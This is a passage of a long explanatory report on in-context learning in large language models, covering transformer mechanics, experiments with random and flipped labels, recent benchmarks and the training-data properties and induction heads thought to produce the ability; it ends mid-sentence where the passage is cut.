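# In-context learning in large language models: whether it is metareasoning, and why it is hard to explain mechanistically

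## What happens when a language model learns from examples in its prompt?

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task because of material in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A user can then type in a few worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, add a new case, and often get the right answer, even when nobody trained the model for that task. The prompt below gives three demonstrations of an invented rule and then a fourth input for the model to complete.

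```
sparrow → dax
hammer → vep
trout → dax
chisel →
```

The answer should be "vep", on the natural reading that animals are "dax" and tools are "vep". Without the demonstrations, "vep" would be an unlikely continuation of "chisel →". But the three demonstrations also fit a rule that assigns "dax" to words with an odd number of letters and "vep" to words with an even number. Both rules give "vep" for "chisel", and they would give different answers only for an input like "saw", a tool with an odd number of letters. A correct completion therefore doesn't show which rule, if either, the model picked up.

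### From the prompt to a prediction

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. "Hammer" is probably one token, while an invented word like "vep" may be two. The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), each vector has 12,288 numbers.

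*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a now common description of the rest. Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer takes in a transformed copy of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. The stream itself only accumulates these results, so what one layer adds remains there for later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

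The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains many attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each. For position $i$, with $x_j$ standing for the vector at position $j$, a head computes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head uses two more matrices to compute a "query" from $x_i$ and a "key" from each $x_j$. It then scores how well the query matches each key and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is therefore separate from what it copies. Training sets all four matrices, but the shares also depend on the prompt.

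The other type of layer is a feedforward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). It transforms the vector at each position separately and moves no information between positions.

The model has to produce its answer at the last arrow in the example. The vector there starts out the same as at the other three arrows, except for information about position. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. Such a model would give the same answer after every arrow, whatever the user had typed before. Adding MLPs alone would not help, since they work on one position at a time. The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer only through attention.

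In one possible route, a head copies information about "chisel" to the last arrow, and an MLP adds something that amounts to "tool". At the second demonstration, other heads have marked the position of "vep" as following a tool. A head in a later layer can then match "tool" with that mark and copy "vep" to the last arrow. The architecture permits this route, but finding out whether a real model takes it requires experiments on that model. Whatever the route, the architecture lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "chisel" cannot affect how the model processes the three demonstrations.

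After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last arrow into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run from the prompt to these probabilities is called a forward pass. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so the answer is generated by next-token prediction, like any other output.

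### What stays fixed and what changes

The model's weights stay fixed throughout this process. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, including the entries of the matrices above and of the MLPs. The activations change from prompt to prompt. These are the numbers that the network computes as it processes the prompt, including the attention shares and the contents of the residual stream. The model can still respond differently to "chisel →" in different prompts, because the weights specify how to compute an answer from the whole prompt. Anything the model picks up from the demonstrations must be in its activations, and is lost when the user deletes the demonstrations.

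In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare a deployed language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. In their account, in-context learning is the only adaptable part of the model, and the transformer combines two extreme rates of change, with attention updating all the time and the MLPs never updating. This picture is useful as long as one remembers that the matrices inside the attention heads are also frozen, and only the results of attention are new each time.

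The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. A developer could have the model predict the output for each of the same three pairs and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce its error. For a new input $x$, the fine-tuned model gives an output $y$ the probability $P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)$, while in-context learning gives it $P_{\theta}(y \mid D, x)$, where $\theta$ is the original weights, $\theta^*$ is the adjusted weights and $D$ is the three demonstrations. After fine-tuning, the prompt can be as short as "chisel →", whereas in-context learning needs the demonstrations in the prompt every time. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

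Fine-tuning and in-context learning do not produce the same learning from the same data. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters on strings of symbols from invented grammars. They either fine-tuned a model on sample strings or put the strings in its prompt without instructions. They then checked whether the model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, for instance 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the model families scored from 0.59 to 0.78. Part of that gap comes from the number of strings, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when the numbers were equal. Fine-tuning lost this advantage when the test used grammars with some of the rules altered. Both methods then performed about equally,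 and did well only on the grammar closest to the original.

In-context learning was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. Rewriting the same grammar in tokens that were rare in the model's training data hurt in-context learning more. An abstract grasp of the grammar should not depend on which tokens express it, so in-context learning in these models relies partly on how familiar the tokens are.

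In a different test, a model did better with facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts about fictional celebrities, each stating a name and then a description. The model was later given a description and had to pick the right name. It was right nearly every time with the facts in its prompt, but almost never after ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always preferred names that had been the correct output somewhere in its training. The difference was much weaker when the facts concerned nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). The prompt also gave hardly any advantage on the hardest part of another test, which required inferences about a category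 from a single fact.

These results are compatible. Ghosh and colleagues mostly tested models on tasks like those in the examples, and adjusting the weights works well for that. The celebrity test required the model to use a fact in a direction in which it had never appeared. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out the inferences it could draw with the facts in its prompt, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting, so the failure is not a limit on what weights can store. Both studies are narrow, since one used fairly small models and the other a single model that is now old. Still, they are enough to rule out treating in-context learning as fast fine-tuning whose result isn't saved.

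### How the ability became known

The ability predates GPT-3. Brown and colleagues credit earlier work on its predecessor, GPT-2, with trying to specify tasks through the prompt. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and answered only 4% of questions correctly on one standard set. Brown and colleagues hypothesized that a model more than a hundred times larger would be much better at learning from its prompt. They tested GPT-3 "zero-shot" (an instruction and no demonstrations), "one-shot" (one demonstration) and "few-shot" (usually 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in a prompt of 2,048 tokens).

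They designed some of the tasks to be unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string with a random symbol or space between the letters, so that "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" should yield "succession". GPT-3 got 8.26% of these right with no demonstrations, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with a hundred. The last figure is its few-shot accuracy, the share of new inputs that a model answers correctly after seeing demonstrations. The task is harder than it looks because GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which usually cover several letters. When the task was to reverse the letters of a word, GPT-3 got fewer than 1 in 200 right even with a hundred demonstrations.

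Demonstrations helped for another reason on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues explain that the passage alone doesn't indicate to a language model that the answer must be exactly one word and end the sentence. A few fill-in-the-blank demonstrations conveyed this, but one was not enough. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, consistent with the general pattern that larger models gained more from demonstrations.

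GPT-3 could already complete sentences, so the handful of LAMBADA passages probably only showed it what form the answer should take. The symbol task looks more like learning, but whether the tasks were new to the model is a separate question, and Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave it open.

### A narrow and a broad sense

Every case so far, apart from the celebrity facts and the unlabelled strings, has involved pairs of inputs and outputs. Learning from such pairs is in-context learning in the narrow sense. Some relation $f$ satisfies $f(x) = y$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in the prompt, and the model has to work out $f$ and apply it to a new $x$.

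Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that learning from examples in a prompt is a small part of a larger phenomenon. They define in-context learning as any use of earlier material that improves later predictions beyond what the current input and its position in the sequence would allow. This includes following an instruction and continuing a series of measurements. It also includes translating better after text saying that a masterful translator is about to speak, a technique that improved translations in 2021. The definition even covers ordinary grammar, since a model predicting the plural "feed" in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats" must have kept track of "boys".

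One objection to this definition is that it counts nearly all language modelling as in-context learning, so the term no longer distinguishes anything. The authors reply that a model which is given a new definition in a text and then uses it correctly has clearly learned something, and that it is a small step from there to a model that keeps track of who owns which pet in a story. That seems right as a point about the word "learning", but it doesn't show that one mechanism underlies all these cases, and the authors themselves suggest that different kinds of in-context learning may interfere with each other. Most of the theories and experiments on how the ability works deal with the narrow sense, so the rest of this report uses the term in that sense unless it says otherwise.

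Even the narrow ability now extends beyond text. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports it in two unmodified video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5. In one test, Omni 1.1 had to swap and shift an image's colour channels by an invented rule. With only the written rule, its output was usually no more accurate than the untouched image, but a single example lowered the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts tried. The video models still perform worse than systems built for particular visual tasks.

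### Two questions

Brown and colleagues described all this as meta-learning, which means using experience of many tasks to learn a new one from little data. In their picture, training is an outer loop in which the model acquires a broad set of skills, and each forward pass contains an inner loop in which it adapts to the task at hand. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, above all deciding which computations to carry out and when to stop. A system that adjusts its processing to three demonstrations could be meta-learning without metareasoning, because its inner loop could consist only of reasoning about sparrows and hammers. This leaves open whether in-context learning is metareasoning or only the product of a training process that happened to yield a good learner.

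The other question is why its mechanism is so hard to find, even though the people who run the model can inspect every weight and record every activation, and the formula for an attention head fits on one line. The procedure that leads from "hammer → vep" to the right answer for "chisel" is a by-product of training the model to predict text. No programmer wrote it, and it is spread over billions of unlabeled weights.

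## Does the model learn a new task or recognise one it already knows?

Demonstrations can help a language model recognise a task it can already do, or teach it a new mapping from inputs to outputs. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning. A few film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" mostly require recognition, because the model's training text contained many reviews. If the demonstrations label animals with a made-up word such as "dax", the model has to learn the label from them, because its training text could not have supplied it.

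The difference lies in whether the pairing of inputs and outputs matters. If a model only recognises the task, then

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_K,y_K)\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big),$$

where $x$ is the new input and $K$ is the number of demonstrations. On the right-hand side the inputs and outputs are two separate heaps. A user could shuffle the labels among the reviews, and the model would classify the next review just as before. If the model has learned the task from the pairs, the shuffle should change its answers.

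Many prompts involve both learning and recognition. In the "dax" example, the model presumably already has the concepts of an animal and a tool, and the demonstrations only supply new names for them.

### What "never trained on" can mean

It is hard to establish that a task is new to a model, because developers train on vast amounts of text that they often keep confidential, and test questions sometimes leak into it. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) raises both problems and also discusses instruction tuning. After learning to predict text, most models are trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions, and a task that never appeared in the original text may closely resemble one of those.

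A task can also be only partly new. A particular sum of two nine-digit numbers has probably never appeared in any training text, but other examples of addition have. A correct answer shows that the model didn't look up that sum, but not whether it could learn addition from a prompt.

Researchers get around this by making up part of the task. The easiest way is to replace meaningful labels with arbitrary ones. Pan and colleagues found that "0" still tended to be associated with "negative", so they randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt. Other researchers generate numbers from random formulas, or strings from invented grammars. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses invented languages, including one in which "vf" means "he" and one written in digits, with zero as the space between words.

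*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in testing models on new material. Experts invented material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real scientific definitions, or drew on obscure and very recent documents. When the researchers removed this material from the prompt, the solving rate fell below 1%, which rules out recall of the answers. But not everything in the tasks is new, since a fictional legal system still has precedents and principles, and the model has read about plenty of real legal systems.

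### Random labels

The first evidence that models might only be recognising tasks came from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with labels drawn at random, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, taken from one of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The paper tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, both by having them predict the label from the input and by choosing the label that made the input most likely.

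Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally did better than prompts with no demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text did more harm, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. So did replacing the labels with random English words when the model had to produce the label itself, which lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The demonstrations therefore helped mostly by showing the model what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not rely on the pairing of inputs with labels to do the task.

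This is good evidence for task recognition, but it is weak evidence against task learning. Random labels contain no rival rule for the model to learn. Suppose that a learner considers two possibilities, the usual mapping and the reversed one, and that each correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the usual mapping by some factor $r > 1$, while each wrong label divides them by $r$. After $c$ correct and $w$ wrong labels,

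$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r^{\,c-w}.$$

With two labels and 16 random draws, $c$ and $w$ will both be around 8, so the odds barely change. The learner keeps giving the usual answers even though it has used every pair, and a model that ignores the pairs gives the same answers. Reversing all the labels would distinguish the two models, because the exponent would then be $-16$.

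The choice of tasks matters too. Sentiment and hate speech are familiar subjects, so the models could learn little from correct labels. Some models also barely beat guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so their scores could not fall much. Min and colleagues noticed this and gave those results less weight. They also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong, though only on two fairly small models. In three of four settings, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of having demonstrations. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, performance fell by nearly 10%.

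### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran the reversal test on larger models. They used six tasks with two labels each and put 16 demonstrations per label in the prompt. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would score below 50%.

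The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels in its prompt to 22.5% with all of them flipped, meaning it gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time. The small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3 dropped only to about chance, so Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models despite its size.

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" describes the ability to override prior knowledge as emerging with size. Its comparison of OpenAI models can't establish that, because OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, which was also trained differently from GPT-3. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they differ only in size. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31% accuracy with flipped labels, while the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell below chance. Yet instruction tuning helped when the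 labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", raising the smallest PaLM's accuracy by 9.6%. It seems to have strengthened the models' reliance on the ordinary meanings of words more than their ability to learn a mapping from the examples.

Pan and colleagues compared three versions of the same 16 classification datasets. One had correct labels, one had random labels, and one consistently replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol and removed all description of the task. They tested models from three families, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters.

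With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or were given more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored around 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations, so task recognition doesn't require a large model. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly and gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones kept improving. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary symbols as with correct natural labels. This difference between small and large models largely explains why random labels did so little harm in the earlier experiments, most of which used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. In Pan and colleagues' data, the accuracy gap between correct and random labels widens as models get larger.

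Models retain old associations even when they can learn a new mapping. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models of the LLaMA and Falcon families usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with as many demonstrations as the experiment allowed. Recognising a known task and learning a new one may also interfere with each other during training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

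Once a model has settled on sentiment as the relevant property, learning that "foo" means positive takes only one bit of information, namely which of two symbols goes with which of two familiar classes. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might do this by mapping the demonstrations back to concepts from its training, which they call an advanced form of task recognition. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that a model can learn efficiently from its prompt if its training data are a mixture of hidden tasks. Wies and colleagues note that the model in that setting is identifying a task more than learning one.

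### Fitting a function to numbers

In numerical tasks, the model needs more information from the prompt. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models 50 input-output examples as plain text and asked for the output of a 51st input. In one test, the output depended on only one of three input variables, which was multiplied by a random weight between 0 and 100. The model had to work out which variable mattered and what the weight was.

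Across 100 such problems, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus made predictions that were off by 0.14 on average. Linear regression, the standard method for this kind of problem, was off by 0.12. Most of that error is probably due to rounding, since the inputs were rounded to two decimal places and a typical weight of 50 turns this into an error of about 0.12. GPT-4 was much less accurate, at 2.26, but more accurate than two widely used machine-learning methods, gradient boosting (2.58) and random forests (5.32).

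A model can't have stored the answer to such a problem, because the weight exists only in the prompt. To come this close, Claude 3 Opus had to infer a number between 0 and 100 from the examples, to within a fraction of a unit, which takes far more than one bit of information. But linear relations are common in the training data, so the family of functions was familiar and only the particular function was new.

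To get away from textbook families, Vacareanu and colleagues made up new functions. One was

$$y = x + 10\sin\!\left(\frac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\!\left(\frac{6\pi x}{100}\right),$$

a rising line with irregular waves. Eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. A method that predicts from nearby examples could do well here without ever finding the formula, so the result shows flexible fitting and leaves open what the models worked out. They struggled when a randomly initialized neural network generated the outputs, though they still generally beat crude strategies like repeating the average. Small transformers trained from scratch on nothing but such functions can also learn new linear functions from a prompt, as *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) found, but Vacareanu's models had only ever had general training.

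### Formal rules and shifted tests

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to answer the question in its title. It starts from the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a learner has learned a task if its error on new cases is, with high probability, below a set bound. De Wynter reads this strictly, requiring the bound to hold even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. A learner that has found the actual rule should still meet the bound.

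De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks. In one, the model has to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. In another, it checks whether a string contains the sequence "abcabb". Others involve following a path through a maze or working out the balance of a vending machine. Programs generated the strings, using arbitrary symbols where possible, so that knowledge of ordinary language would be of little use. Each model saw up to 100 demonstrations, then test cases from the same distribution or from one of four others, increasingly far from it. De Wynter also gave 5% of the entries wrong labels, so that a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%, and a higher score would hint at memorized answers.

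The table gives the best average over the models for six of the tasks, next to the score of the best of three simple methods (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network). Guessing would give about 50% on every task except the last.

| Task | Language models, best average | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Even number of zeros? | 80% | 95% |
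| Result of a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Is a maze route valid? | 63% | not tested |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 72% |
| Compute a vending machine's balance | 16% | not tested |

The models solved the first task and failed the last. The string search and the maze route are formally similar, since a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can do either, but the models' scores on them differ by 31 points. This unevenness counts against a general ability to infer rules. The models also needed many more demonstrations than "few-shot" implies, with average accuracy peaking at 50 to 100.

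The simple methods trained on 2,000 examples and the language models saw at most 100, so the comparison counts less against the language models than the scores alone suggest. A rising score also doesn't always mean that a model is learning the rule. On a second maze task, average accuracy rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with a hundred. The 9% is far below chance for a yes-or-no question because de Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. Part of the gain therefore came from learning what form the answer should take, as it had for GPT-3 on LAMBADA.

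Some of the variations resemble the random-label experiments. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to that of the normal prompts with more demonstrations. Changing the order of the demonstrations made little difference. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every demonstration was labelled "no" as with the normal mixture. Many of these prompts also described the task in words, so the model didn't depend on the labels alone. Still, a model that learns the rule by comparing positive and negative cases should have done worse without any positive ones.

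Accuracy fell as the test cases became less similar to the demonstrations. The decline was about three and a half times as steep with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its reasoning, as with prompts that contained only demonstrations, although chain of thought gave the best result on four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but is not robust, because the models pick up regularities in the particular examples instead of the rule behind them.

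That description is fair for these four models, but it doesn't distinguish in-context learning from other machine learning, because the simple methods also got worse on shifted data in every task except counting zeros. The language models lost only a few points on average across tasks. The study leaves out reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought by default. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to shifts.

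### Extrapolation directed by the prompt

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose that a language model extrapolates from its training data, and that the prompt determines which part of the data it extrapolates from. They call this context-directed extrapolation, and it would make sense of both the successes and the failures. They reject two popular views. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce likely sequences from their training text. The other is that large models have developed advanced reasoning.

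Their example against the parrot view is a prompt that states 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, followed by "8 + 3 =". In ordinary text the most likely continuation is 11, but a language model answers 12, following the rule $a + b + 1$.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue against advanced reasoning by citing failures on tasks that keep their structure but lose their familiar wording. In Blocksworld, a planner must rearrange coloured blocks step by step. GPT-4 solved at best 35.6% of the problems. With terms like "blue block" consistently replaced by unrelated words, it solved none without a demonstration and 2% with one. A planner that had grasped the structure would perform just as well whatever the blocks were called. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also argue that demonstrations leave the hardest part to the user, who has already found the relevant generalization and chosen examples to show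 it.

The results on task learning support part of this view, because performance depends on how close a task is to the training data, even when the logic stays the same. Pan's models did better with letters and numbers as labels than with rarer symbols, and Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewrote a grammar in rare tokens. Flipped labels are also harder for models to follow than ordinary ones, though they are logically as simple.

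But the idea that the prompt selects among existing knowledge doesn't fully explain the regression results. Claude 3 Opus could have selected "linear function" from its training, but it had to estimate the weight from the examples. If that also counts as extrapolation, the term covers both following flipped labels and resisting them, and it predicts very little unless someone can say in advance how far a model can extrapolate. A system can also rely on prior assumptions and still be learning. Linear regression does well on linear data because it assumes linearity, and no method can generalize from examples without some assumption of this kind.

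The account is therefore most useful as a claim about limits. It predicts that models will do badly when a prompt contradicts their training, and that they will not go beyond what a user has shown them. Most of the evidence for those limits came from models like GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

### Unfamiliar rules in 2026

Models still had trouble in 2026 following rules that go against their training. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured how often models obeyed explicit rules for writing a program. They complied more than 99% of the time when a rule matched what they would have done anyway. Counter-intuitive rules produced a gap of 9.3 points, and rewording the rules more or less compactly did not close it. These rules are instructions rather than demonstrations, but they create the same conflict as flipped labels. *Absurd World* (2026) likewise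 found failures in small, fully specified tasks that arose specifically when the stated rules contradicted what a model had learned to expect.

Unfamiliar programming languages produced a much larger gap. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) gave five leading models of early 2026 the same 80 problems in ordinary languages like Python and in five obscure ones, such as Brainfuck. The best models solved every problem in the ordinary languages, but scores in the obscure ones ranged from 0 to 11%, and demonstrations in the prompt didn't close the gap. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of this, because Brainfuck has only eight commands and is laborious even for experienced human programmers.

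Each CL-bench prompt contains all the new knowledge its task requires, in documents averaging about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of the ten models in the original test. The ten averaged 11.8% on the hardest category, where a model must discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues concluded that context learning in leading models "remains remarkably poor".

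The scoring makes these numbers look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the response meets every criterion, and tasks have nearly 17 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion with 92% probability, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. So GPT-5.1 may have absorbed most of each document and still missed at least one criterion in most tasks. It is also no longer among the leading models, so its score is weak evidence of what they can do now.

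The most recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays the opening of an obscure wilderness adventure board game ten times. The score is the better result from the last two rounds, out of 21 possible objectives. The model gets the rulebook but no examples of good play, and it can keep notes between rounds. Any improvement has to come through text that the model reads, so this is in-context learning in the broad sense, with the model's own experience in place of a user's demonstrations.

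To separate learning from general skill, Epoch AI compared these scores with those from runs that had only two rounds, both of which counted. In July 2026, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human player on average. At first, it did so by using a single card that let it skip much of the game's strategy. The best human player had found the same trick, and Epoch AI has since banned the card.

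An audit of an earlier version of the test found that the models' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes, so this form of learning was clearly inefficient and may still be. But the models had to find the generalizations in those notes by playing, without a user picking them out, and Epoch AI chose the game because the models were unlikely to have memorized it. This doesn't fit the claim that a model can only do what a user has already demonstrated.

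## Why does training to predict the next token produce this ability?

Training to predict the next token rewards learning from context because text comes from many sources, and a model that works out what kind of text it is reading makes better predictions. The training objective itself never mentions tasks or demonstrations. For a sequence of tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

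$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s_{n+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_n),$$

averaged over the training text. But every prediction in this sum can draw on all the tokens before it.

Suppose a body of text contains two equally common kinds of document. In one kind, "7" follows "3" 90% of the time and "1" follows it otherwise. In the other kind, the percentages are reversed. After a "3", a model that uses only the current token can do no better than assign "7" and "1" a probability of 50% each, for an average error of 1 bit per prediction. If "3" has already occurred once in the document, the same continuation will follow again with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that uses this reduces its average error to 0.68 bits. A model given the kind of document would average 0.47 bits.

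This explains why learning from context lowers a model's error, but not why training produces this ability. A model can also lower its error by storing facts in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. Whether it ends up learning from context or in its weights depends on its architecture, its training data and how long it trains.

### The induction head

The best-understood mechanism for using earlier occurrences is the induction head. Take the sequence 3 7 1 3, where the model has to predict the next token. The likely answer is 7, because 7 followed the earlier 3. A transformer can get there with two attention heads in successive layers:

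1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The vector for 7 now also contains "comes after 3", the vector for 1 contains "comes after 7", and the vector for the last 3 contains "comes after 1".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last position computes its query from the current token, 3. It computes the keys from what the first layer added. The query matches the key at the second position, where the vector contains "comes after 3", so nearly all the attention goes there.
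3. The head copies the token at that position, 7, to the last position, and the model gives 7 a high probability.

A single attention layer can't do this. Before the first layer runs, the vector at the second position contains only "7" and its place in the sequence, so the key computed from it can't reflect that a 3 came before. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found that a two-layer transformer converged to the right solution on sequences of this type, but a one-layer transformer did not.

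When the current token has occurred several times, the attention is spread over all the positions that came after it. In 3 7 1 3 7 2 3 1 3, two of the three earlier 3s preceded a 7 and one preceded a 1, so the head's output is two parts 7 and one part 1. This version is known as a statistical induction head. It computes

$$\hat{P}(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu}}{n_\mu},$$

where $m_{\tau\mu}$ is how often token $\tau$ has followed token $\mu$ so far, and $n_\mu$ is how often any token has followed $\mu$.

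The same architecture can handle longer patterns. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough when the next token depends on any fixed number of preceding tokens, whereas the best earlier construction needed three layers. This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never reach them. For sequences in which the next token depends only on the current one, the paper also proves that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, finds an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer.

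An induction head that matches identical tokens would not solve the "chisel →" prompt, because "chisel" occurs in it only once. The head would have to match by category, pairing "chisel" with "hammer" because both are tools. How much large models rely on induction heads of any kind is a separate question.

### Bursts and rare words

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the properties of text that lead a model to learn from context. They used images instead of words so that they could control the data. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight handwritten characters from various alphabets, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look for a matching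 character in the sequence and copy its label. To find out which it did, the researchers tested it on characters it had never seen, randomly labelled 0 or 1 in each new sequence, so that it could do better than guessing only by using the labels in the sequence.

The transformer learned from context only if its training data were bursty, meaning that the same character often appeared several times in one sequence. Ordinary text is also bursty. Most articles never mention a given surname, but one that mentions it once will probably mention it again. The data also needed many different characters. In-context learning improved as the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, because each class appeared less often and was harder to memorise. More varied drawings of each character also helped. They made both memorising and copying from context harder, but had a larger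 effect on memorising.

In most of these experiments, a model that got better at one kind of learning got worse at the other, but language models do both. Chan and colleagues got a model to do both by training it on a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank $x$ appears with a probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the model memorised the most common classes and still learned new ones from context. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, which may help explain why language models can do both, though the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

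People seem to be sensitive to the same features of data. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same rule-learning task, varying how diverse and how repetitive the examples were. The people and the transformers responded to these changes in very similar ways.

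### The task-diversity threshold

Task diversity, the number of different tasks in the training data, has a similar effect, and in one setting it has a sharp threshold. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights $\mathbf{w}$. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input $\mathbf{x}$ of eight random numbers and an output $y = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ plus noise. The researchers fixed a pool of $M$ tasks, trained the transformer on fresh examples of them, and tested it on tasks outside the pool.

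They compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. A perfect memoriser knows the pool and averages its tasks according to how well each fits the examples so far:

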